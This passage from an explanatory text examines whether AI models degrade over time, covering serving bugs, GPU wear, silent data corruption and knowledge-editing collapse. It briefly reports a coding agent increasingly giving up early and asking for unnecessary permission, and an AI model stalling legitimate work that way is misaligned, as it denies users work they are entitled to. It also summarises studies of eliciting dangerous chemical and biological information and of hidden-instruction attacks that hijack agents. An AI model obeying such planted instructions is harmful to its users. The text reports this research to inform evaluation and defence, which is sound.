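A normal test records only whether the model misbehaved. Their method uses the elicitation probability of each test query, which carries information even when no output is bad. Much of the risk in a deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the task is to estimate how high the highest one will be among n queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes, suggests a formula for this. If p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

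−ln p = A × n^(−c)

where A and c are constants. Jones and colleagues transform both sides so that the relation becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose −ln p is 16 for the riskiest query in 100 and 8 for the riskiest in 1,000. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the forecast is 4 for 10,000 queries and 2 for 100,000. The riskiest query in a test of 1,000 therefore triggers the behaviour about once in 3,000 attempts, and the riskiest in a deployment of 100,000 is forecast to trigger it about once in seven.

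The main experiments used Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models, and covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers generated 100,000 queries per substance so they could check each forecast against the truth. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment.

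The extreme-value method, which fits a line to the top ten test queries, had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test queries, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

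The extreme-value method was better than the simpler method at forecasting how many queries would exceed a given risk level. Its forecasts were off by factors of about 6 or 7, compared with 2,000 or more for the simpler method. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

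These forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that distribution changes, and they note that attackers adapt their queries to the model. Their largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones covers six.

They also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, as a real-time measure of how close a model is to some undesired behaviour. This is the best candidate for a damage variable in a model with fixed weights, because it can be measured before any failure and, as a running maximum, rises with use and never falls. But it measures how much of the failure region users have explored so far, not a change in the model. Similarly, the highest flood on record for a river rises over the centuries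 even in a constant climate, and next year's flood does not depend on the record. Two copies of a model with the same operational profile have the same chance of failing on the next query, even if one has already received a much riskier query than the other. The candidate therefore fails the third criterion, that equal values mean equal risk.

### Three serving bugs in 2025

Users sometimes report that a model has got worse since its release. In August 2025 a growing number complained about Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the software that runs the model. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or time of day.

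The routing bug began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to the model Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how requests were distributed among servers made the bug much more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a correction on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September.

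About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low misrouting rate can affect that many users. At a steady 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have had about a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. The requests were not independent, however, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. As a result, some users had long runs of bad answers and others had none.

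The corruption bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

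The history of the compiler bug goes back further, to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to correct the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

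But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault. The servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3, and then switched to an exact method. As with the Patriot, a partial correction had exposed a fault that did little harm before.

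Anthropic reported the share of requests affected only for the routing bug. That share rose from 0.8% to 16% in under four weeks. It jumped after a change to the servers instead of rising gradually with use, and reversing the changes restored quality, although the rise would look like wear on a graph of failures against time.

On Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the corruption and compiler bugs did not occur. Bedrock serves the same weights, according to Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, an October 2026 newsletter article. The weights were the same age, so a flaw that grew with age would have shown up on both platforms.

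Anthropic's own tests failed to detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Three overlapping bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports contradicted each other and looked like random variation.

### Later complaints about quality

Complaints about Claude Code returned in early 2026. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 coding sessions and concluded that the agent had become worse since February. Instances of the agent giving up early or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day, according to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*. Laurenzo linked the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning. Anthropic replied that the update changed only what users saw.

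In April Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identified three other causes, all of them changes to the product around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion was repeated at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic corrected this on 10 April.
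- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. In a later test this lowered scores by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The date of the first change fits Laurenzo's warning sign but not the complaint that the decline began in February. Developers who called the models directly, without Claude Code, saw no effect. The deletion bug is a small case of software aging, because a session that had been idle for an hour worked less well from then on, and starting a new session removed the problem.

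Users made similar complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that a week-long investigation had found no single large cause. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug had made the model switch languages mid-answer. Some older hardware also performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it from service. In September 2026, after users complained about the quality of a newer model, Astra, the head of Codex announced that the team had fixed several defects, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026).

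The software around a model changes far more often than the model does. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, studied five open-source harnesses, the programs that give a coding agent its instructions and tools and manage its context. These had between 1.5 and 18 new releases a week. The researchers ran 35 successive releases of one harness with the same model on the same 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved rose and fell between releases but did not improve significantly overall, while the later versions used nearly twice as many tokens. Each change they identified as the cause of a drop in quality had passed the project's automatic checks, and users usually blamed the model for such drops.

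Asking a model the same questions at regular intervals can test such complaints, because it holds the operational profile constant. Tech Trenches describes a public tracker called LiveNerf that puts the same 78 hard questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day. On 24 October 2026 a departing member of the Claude Code team asked on social media whether the model had become "dumber", and the post had more than 900,000 views within a day or so. The tracker had shown no change up to 23 October, but this does not settle the matter because it had no reading yet for the day of the post. The tracker also sets the amount of reasoning itself, so it would have missed the March change to the default amount.

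### When the world changes

A model's error rate can also rise when neither its weights nor the software around it changes. A model trained before an election will keep naming the previous president, and one trained before a programming library changed its commands will keep writing the old ones. These answers are no longer correct, so the failure region has grown. The operational profile can also shift. Tibo found that Codex users were connecting more and more external tools, while OpenAI's tests favoured simple setups. Caulkins's comparison of old software to milk applies here, since an unused copy of a model goes out of date as fast as one in constant use. Fetching current information for the context or training the model further can help, but a fresh copy of the same weights cannot.

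### How a car safety standard classifies AI errors

Engineers who build AI into cars have to decide which kind of failure they are dealing with, because each kind requires different safety methods. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers dangerous behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO, the international standards body that published the document, already lists it for revision.

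*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to a network that recognises traffic signs. It deals with output insufficiencies, which are errors that arise because the trained component is not good enough at its task. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers random hardware faults and what Hawkins calls classic systematic faults. Under this division, a flaw in the weights that makes the network miss stop signs in low sun is an output insufficiency. Anthropic's routing bug would be a systematic error, and a weight altered by a failing chip would be a random hardware error.

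In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, output insufficiencies and systematic errors both come from design faults. It is still useful to treat output insufficiencies separately. Engineers can usually correct a wrong line of code once they find it, but they cannot expect a trained network to be right every time, so they set a tolerable failure rate. One requirement in the example is that the network correctly detects stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. Developers must also list the known insufficiencies and where in the input space they occur, which partly describes the failure region.

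Hawkins points out that a car sees each stop sign in many frames, so a network with a 95% detection rate has several chances to detect it. If misses in different frames were independent, the chance of missing three in a row would be 1 in 8,000. But successive frames show the same sign in the same light, so they are likely to fall in the same failure region, and a network that misses the sign in one frame will often miss it in the next.

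## Physical wear in the chips that run neural networks

The chips that store and multiply a neural network's weights wear, though the weights themselves do not. Most large networks run on GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. A GPU's billions of transistors and its dense, microscopic metal wiring both deteriorate with use. The resulting errors fall into the hardware category of ISO/PAS 8800, the car safety standard.

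### How a wire in a chip wears out

An electric current is a stream of electrons, which push on the metal atoms they collide with. In a household cable the push is too weak to matter. The wires in a chip are so thin, and the current in them so concentrated, that the atoms gradually drift along with the electrons, a process called electromigration. Metal piles up at one end of the wire, and a gap, or void, opens at the other. As the void grows, the wire's resistance rises until the circuit stops working. The earliest commercial integrated circuits failed this way after about three weeks of use.

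In 1969 J. R. Black published a formula for how long such a wire lasts. In the usual modern form, which Rovitto gives in *Black's Equation*, the mean time to failure is

MTTF = A j^(−n) exp(Eₐ / k_B T)

Here j is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area, and T is the temperature in kelvins. Eₐ is the activation energy, roughly the energy an atom needs to leave its place, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. A and n are constants that engineers find by testing.

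For two identical wires that carry the same current, A and j cancel, and the ratio of their lifetimes depends only on temperature:

exp[(Eₐ/k_B)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

A typical activation energy for copper wiring is 0.9 electronvolts. At that value, a wire lasts about 4.7 times as long at 85 °C (358 K) as at 105 °C (378 K). A wire that would last ten years at the lower temperature therefore lasts just over two at the higher one.

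Manufacturers use the same formula to compress years of wear into a short test. Wires fail about 12,000 times as fast in an oven at 300 °C as they do at 105 °C, so about seven hours of testing can stand in for ten years of use. The forecast is sensitive to the activation energy, however. For one early failure mechanism in copper, this is about 0.83 eV, and the same seven-hour test then implies a life of less than five years. In *Electromigration of Cu Interconnects Under AC and DC Test Conditions*, Keller, Read and colleagues (2011) still concluded that accelerated tests predict life in normal operation well.

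Rovitto reports that most estimates of n lie between 1 and 3. A value near 2 indicates that most of a wire's life passes before a void forms, while a value near 1 indicates that most of it passes as the void grows. Metal fatigue has two similar stages, in which a crack forms and then grows.

Black's equation predicts how long a typical new wire will last under a given load, as N does in Miner's rule. It does not describe the condition of a particular wire, which engineers can assess by measuring the wire's resistance. In *Experimental Characterization of Electromigration-Induced Stress Evolution in a 22nm-Technology* (2026), Rothe, Lienig and colleagues counted a wire as failed when its resistance had risen by 10%.

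They also tested newer models, which follow the mechanical stress in a wire until it is high enough for a void to form. These models explain why some wires never fail. In a short wire, the displaced atoms can push back hard enough to balance the push of the electrons before any void appears. By the limit that Rothe and colleagues measured, a wire shorter than about 23 micrometres would survive indefinitely at 30 milliamperes per square micrometre. But the models predicted lifetimes poorly. One way of fitting them predicted that long wires would last about five times as long as they did, and another underestimated the lives of short wires by 71% to 97%. Black's equation, which is simple and conservative, remains the industry standard.

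Transistors also age, mostly by switching more slowly. A clock times the chip's operations, and each signal has to arrive before the next tick. Designers leave some margin, so a transistor can slow down for years without causing an error. Once the margin is gone, a signal arrives late and the chip records a wrong bit.

### Permanent, intermittent and transient faults

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces permanent chip faults to manufacturing defects that the factory's tests missed, weak structures that break early in service, and ageing. A permanent fault can cause an error every time the chip uses the damaged circuit, or only intermittently, at certain temperatures or voltages or with certain input numbers. A transient fault, such as a bit flip from a cosmic ray, leaves no damage, so the circuit works correctly the next time.

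Replacing a GPU with a new one of the same model will usually fix a permanent fault, but that doesn't prove the old chip wore out, because it may have had the defect since it left the factory. To establish wear, engineers need evidence that the chip once worked correctly or that it is getting worse.

### How one wrong number spreads

Many chip faults cause silent data corruption, a wrong result that no built-in check reports. Memory has error-correcting codes, extra bits that typically let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a stored value and detect two. But these codes do not check arithmetic, so if a faulty circuit multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the memory stores the wrong product as a valid number.

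The harm depends largely on which bit is wrong. A GPU stores a number in a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest hold the digits. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.2 changes it by about 0.000000015, while flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10^37. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponent case.

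Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so one wrong number can enter thousands of sums in the next layer. In a language model, the attention step, which combines information from different tokens, can then carry the error to later positions in the text. A small error barely changes a sum of thousands of correct terms, but a wrong value as large as 10^37 outweighs all the others. Further multiplication can push it beyond the largest number the number format allows. The chip may then return NaN, short for "not a number", and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

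Chai and colleagues injected random bit flips into GPU instructions while six small language models were running. With one flip per run, 78.3% of runs on average gave exactly the normal output, and the other 21.7% crashed or gave a different one. With eight flips, 85.6% of runs went wrong. If each flip had an independent 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the figure for eight would be

1 − 0.783^8 ≈ 86%

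The close agreement suggests that each flip is a separate shock and that earlier flips do not weaken the model against later ones.

Flips in the lowest 13 bits produced a wrong output less than 1% of the time. The rate reached about 24% for the top exponent bit in the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models. Crashes depended less on the bit's position because they came mostly from corrupted memory addresses. The final layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into scores for each token, was the most vulnerable component. The normalisation steps, which rescale numbers to a standard range, were the least vulnerable.

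### Faulty GPUs in 35 million hours of training

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored language model training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to find out how often silent corruption occurs. Their detector, AEGIS, compares the results of calculations that training software already repeats to save memory. It also computes checksums for some matrix multiplications and repeats any multiplication that looks suspicious. AEGIS slowed training by only 0.86%.

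Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every 220 years on a single GPU and one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. Other methods later found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the calculation that AEGIS did not check.

Every incident could be reproduced on the same GPU, which points to lasting defects rather than cosmic rays. Reproducing an incident could take many attempts, however, because one GPU gave a different result in only 1 of 50 identical training runs. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected 2 of 8 faulty machines, but these were unusually hard cases because all eight had passed screening before entering service.

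Restarting a GPU can hide a hardware fault without repairing it. One device passed every test right after a reboot, but the same memory fault returned a month later. A restart did clear the Patriot's clock error, because it existed only in the program's state.

Of the 18 incidents, 13 occurred in the first half of the monitoring period and 5 in the second, because operators removed each faulty GPU they found. A fleet's failure rate can therefore fall while individual chips are getting worse.

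The best evidence that GPUs wear in use comes from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU had started to give wrong results, its error rate typically rose. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy computation had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits.

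These percentages describe a small group of devices that had already failed. Calculating a hazard rate would also require the number of healthy GPUs at each age. The rising error rate of individual chips is stronger evidence of wear, because a changing mix of devices cannot explain it.

### Injected faults during training

Real defects are too rare and unpredictable for controlled experiments, so researchers also create faults deliberately. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced such patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training two small GPT-2 models from scratch, for a total of 7,664 runs.

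In 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the model and number format, the fault made no measurable difference to the finished model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 1% of normal. The results for the smaller model were:

| Number format | Unchanged | Worse or otherwise changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
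| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

With FP8, training nearly always either failed outright or finished unharmed. Silent damage was more likely with FP16. When a fault occurred at every step in FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of finished models had perplexities of 192 or more. Faults that occurred in at most 1% of steps had no detectable effect on perplexity in any format. Faults that began early in training did more harm than those that began later.

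Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass, and in the signals that the backward pass sends from layer to layer, did the most damage. Errors in the final corrections to the weights did little damage, partly because the software averages those corrections over all 16 GPUs.

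Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, reached a different conclusion about the forward pass. They flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training Llama-type models on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect, and almost all of the lasting harm came from the backward pass. The type of fault may explain the disagreement, since a defect in a real circuit often corrupts a group of neighbouring numbers rather than a single bit.

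Both experiments show that the frequency of faults matters. Altenbernd and colleagues measured the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, after 1,000 steps. It was 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in one step out of 1,000. It rose to 4.33 with a fault in one step out of 100, 4.77 with one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step. Training can evidently recover from an occasional bad step if enough good ones follow.

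In longer runs with faults chosen to be harmful, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. A detector that checked for abnormally large weight changes, and repeated the step when it found one, returned the loss to normal and slowed training by about 1%. The experimenters switched the fault off during the repeat, but a GPU with a permanent fault might produce the same error again.

*LLM-PRISM* and the Llama experiments both used fairly small models. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which studied real defective hardware, found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training already is, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest models.

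### Injected faults in agents

A language model working as an agent chooses actions, such as calls to other programs, and reads the results. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) compared normal agents with ones that had two flipped bits in a single randomly chosen weight. They flipped two bits because common error-correcting codes can repair one. The weight stayed corrupted throughout each run. The experiment covered 218 tasks and 6,814 runs.

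On a set of smart-home tasks, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the average output grew by 51%. Most of the extra text came from a few runs in which the model repeated one token until it reached its limit. Agents never recovered from this repetition in the multi-step tasks, but they sometimes recovered from badly formed tool calls by noticing that an action had not worked and trying again. The recovery rate was between 3% and 26%, depending on the model.

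Some faults produced fluent, valid actions with a wrong number or the wrong recipient. Averages can also hide an unusually harmful fault. In tests of whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent, random faults changed the success rate of attacks by less than two percentage points. Rubey and colleagues then chose one fault that had let an attack through and tested it on every task. With that fault, attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%. The agent did slightly better than normal on ordinary tasks, so an operator who checked only those would have missed the problem.

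These errors can multiply during a run, as an agent's errors can on healthy hardware, but the corrupted weight itself does not get worse. It behaves like a design fault that only one copy of the model has.

### Why users seldom see gradual decline

Models rarely deteriorate slowly as the GPUs they run on wear out, mainly because the weights are stored in a file. When a server restarts, it reloads them from an exact copy, which removes any flipped bits in its memory. If the chip is faulty, the operator can move the model to another one. In *PHOENIX*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a training system that replaces a failed machine with a spare and resumes in about 40 seconds.

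Most faults have no effect, and many of the rest cause a crash or obvious nonsense, which prompts an operator to act. A steady decline would require a long series of small, harmful errors that nobody detected, but networks tend to tolerate small errors. A large service also spreads its requests over many chips, so one bad GPU affects only some of the answers. When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, it found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, but "older" may refer to an earlier type of chip rather than a worn one.

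If a faulty GPU distorts a network's weights during training, the damage can persist because training software regularly saves the weights in checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defect visibly disturbs training only once in 10,000 steps, engineers may save ten or more corrupted checkpoints before they discover it.

Replacing the GPU at that point prevents further errors but leaves the existing ones in the weights. Every copy of the finished model contains these errors, which are design faults in the model even though chip wear caused them.

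### The five criteria for the chip and the model

For a single wire in a laboratory, resistance is a good damage variable. It rises as the void grows, and engineers can measure it before the circuit stops working, without counting failures. The wire's history of use seems to matter little, since Keller and colleagues found that only the net time under direct current affected its life. The growth law found in oven tests also applies to normal use, within the limits of the activation energy.

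A GPU in a data centre meets the criteria much less well, because it wears but its operators have no good way to tell how much. Nobody measures the resistance of its individual wires, and Zheng and colleagues found that error-correction counts, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same on defective and healthy devices. The GPU's rate of wrong results tends to grow, but the first criterion excludes it because it is a count of the chip's failures. It is also an unreliable guide to risk, because a GPU that fails constantly on one kind of calculation may perform another perfectly. Age is unreliable too, because lifetimes in the tests by Rothe and colleagues varied so much that about one long wire in six would fail before reaching 60% of the typical life.

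The number of flipped bits in a deployed model's weights could serve as a measure of accumulated damage. An operator can count them at any time by comparing the weights in memory with the original file, and only a reload or another repair reliably removes them. However, equal counts do not mean equal risk, since one flipped exponent bit can do more harm than hundreds of flips in the least significant bits. The rate at which flips accumulate depends on the chip, so a growth law for one server would not carry over to another. The count also misses arithmetic errors, which can spoil an answer without changing the weights.

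For a model in training, a more promising candidate is the distance between its weights and those of an identical model trained without faults. Tyagi and colleagues found that this distance kept growing once the faults began, even in some runs where the loss looked normal. However, measuring it requires a second, fault-free training run, which would be far too expensive for a large model. The distance also fails the third criterion, because Altenbernd and colleagues found that a larger distance did not always mean a higher loss.

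## Repeated knowledge edits to one model

Knowledge editing deliberately changes a language model's weights to correct a single fact without retraining the model. One edit usually does little harm, but after hundreds or thousands of edits, many models quite suddenly lose both the new facts and their general abilities. This is the closest parallel in neural networks to metal fatigue, in which a part survives many small loads and then breaks.

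### How one edit works

Suppose a model learned in training that the latest iPhone is the iPhone 16, and Apple then releases a new one. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method for replacing such a fact, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It changes one matrix, a grid of weights, in one layer of the network. The input to this matrix is a list of numbers called a key, which here represents the subject, "iPhone". The output is another list, called a value, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. If W is the matrix, k the key and v the value, then

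v = Wk

An edit takes four steps, three of which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes in plain terms:

1. Choose a layer that strongly influences the answer.
2. Run the prompt through the model and record the key k at the last token of the subject.
3. Search for a new value that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the output of W. The search makes many small adjustments to the value and none to the weights.
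4. Add a matrix ΔW to W, so that the old key now produces the new value.

In its simplest form, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, use for their analysis, the added matrix is

ΔW = (v_new − v_old) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Here v_old is the current output for the key, ‖k‖ is the key's length, and kᵀ is the key written as a row. The full formula also uses statistics on keys from ordinary text, so that the edit changes their outputs as little as possible.

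For example, take a matrix that returns every two-number key unchanged, and suppose we want the key (1, 1) to give (3, 1) instead. The formula adds a matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which produces the intended value. The key (1, −1) is at right angles to the edited key, so it still gives (1, −1). But (1, 0) partly overlaps with the edited key, so its value changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), an unintended change half as large as the one made to the value for (1, 1).

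Real matrices have far more room. The matrix that editors change in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or almost 59 million numbers. But keys still overlap, so every edit slightly changes the output for some other keys.

An edit is also narrower than a person's change of mind. The ROME paper notes that changing both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" requires two separate edits.

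### How edits add up

In sequential editing, each edit adds a matrix to the weight matrix that the previous edits produced. The total change is the sum of the added matrices, and its size depends on their directions as well as their number.

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the original matrix has a norm of 100 and each edit has a norm of 1. If 400 edits are all at right angles to each other, the total change has a norm of √400 = 20, or 20% of the original. If all 400 point in the same direction, the total change has a norm of 400, or 400% of the original. Adding up the individual norms, as the Palmgren-Miner rule adds up damage, would give 400 in both cases.

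The norm of the edited matrix is a less sensitive measure of the change. If the total change is at right angles to the original weights, the edited matrix has a norm of √(100² + 20²) ≈ 102 in the first case and √(100² + 400²) ≈ 412 in the second. A change whose norm is 20% of the original's therefore raises the matrix's norm by only 2%.

Real edits are partly related to one another. In *DeltaEdit*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how much such edits interfere. They split each edit into a part that determines which keys trigger it and a part that determines how it changes the output. Interference is strong when one fact's key also triggers other edits and the edits change the output in similar directions. In tests on Llama 3 8B and the older GPT2-XL, editing success fell as interference built up, and fell sharply once interference passed a certain level.

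### Growing weights and falling scores

In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits to GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). With all four methods they used, including ROME, the norm of the edited matrices rose while the rest of the model stayed the same, and scores on eight language tests got worse.

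The damage also spread beyond the edited layer. After 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17 of GPT2-XL, the vectors leaving layer 40 were about half their normal length. Gupta and colleagues had trained simple classifiers to recognise which layer of the original model a vector came from, with almost perfect accuracy. On the edited model, the classifiers made mistakes starting with vectors from just after the edited layer.

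A rising norm is not harmful in itself. The same researchers found that it also rises, without hurting performance, when developers train a whole model further, probably because all the matrices grow together. But editing can raise the norm far more than fine-tuning does. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured the L1 norm, which uses absolute values instead of squares. In the edited layer of GPT2-XL, it rose by 317% with ROME and by 61% with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. With ordinary fine-tuning, it changed by at most 0.27%.

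### Damage to the strongest directions

A matrix can be written as a sum of simple mappings. Each mapping measures how far an input points in one direction, multiplies the result by a strength called a singular value, and sends it out in another direction. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which of these mappings matter most in Llama 3 8B. When they kept only the strongest mappings, which together made up 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 63% of its performance on language tests. They also found that random changes of equal norm caused sharp losses when added to the strongest groups of mappings but had almost no effect when added to the weakest.

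They then used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits in 20 rounds of 100, drawn from CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false facts. Scores were stable for about ten rounds, then fell quickly and were close to zero by round 20. They tracked the damage by measuring how similar the strongest part of the matrix was to the same part of the original. This similarity dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for some 500 edits. The individual directions turned more gradually and were almost at right angles to their original directions by round 20.

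Their remedy, REVIVE, removes any component of an edit that involves the strongest mappings. On GPT-J it also nearly stopped the growth in the norm:

| Edits | Norm with MEMIT | Norm with MEMIT and REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.5 | 105.5 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 153.6 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 159.3 |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 163.5 |

After 10,000 edits, the model with REVIVE gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 98% of cases. Without REVIVE, the figure was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

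### Editors with and without a history

Editing methods, or editors, differ in how they treat earlier edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compare three types:

- A history-agnostic editor protects keys from ordinary text but not the keys of earlier edits. ROME and MEMIT are of this type when someone applies them repeatedly.
- A history-regularised editor also protects the keys of earlier edits.
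- A batch-equivalent editor, which they propose, always produces the weights that would result from applying all the edits so far to the original model at once.

They built all three versions of several editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit is a null-space editor, which confines each edit to directions that the keys of ordinary facts hardly use. In the two-number example, an editor protecting the key (1, 0) could change only what the matrix does with the second number.

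Liu, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to each of four open models. The history-agnostic versions typically deteriorated after a few hundred edits, and the history-regularised ones after several thousand. The batch-equivalent versions still worked after all 10,000. With batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, 98.8% of CounterFact edits were successful after the first 1,000 and 91.3% after 10,000. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%.

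They also tested other editors on Llama 3 8B. MEND uses a second network to calculate its edits, PMET is a refinement of MEMIT, and SimIE and HSE both take account of earlier edits. The success rates on CounterFact were:

| Editor | After 300 edits | After 6,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0% | 0% |
| PMET | 79.7% | 0% |
| SimIE | 98.8% | 0% |
| HSE | 99.3% | 64.6% |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | 99.3% | 96.4% |

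After 300 edits the last three look equally healthy, but one of them is useless by 6,000.

### Linear, logarithmic and constant bounds

To explain these differences, Liu, Liu and colleagues worked out the largest norm that the edited matrix can have after t edits. For the three types of editor the bounds are

history-agnostic: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + (C_r / 2√λ) t

history-regularised: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + (C_r C_k / α)(1 + log t)

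batch-equivalent: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + C_r C_k / α

W₀ is the original matrix. C_k is the length of the longest key, and C_r is the largest gap between a desired output and the current one. The constants λ and α are larger when the keys cover all directions well.

The first bound grows linearly because each edit can add at most the same fixed amount. The second grows logarithmically because the protected keys accumulate, so edit s can add at most a constant divided by s, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t grows only as fast as the logarithm of t. The third does not grow because the editor finds one compromise among all the edits instead of adding their changes together.

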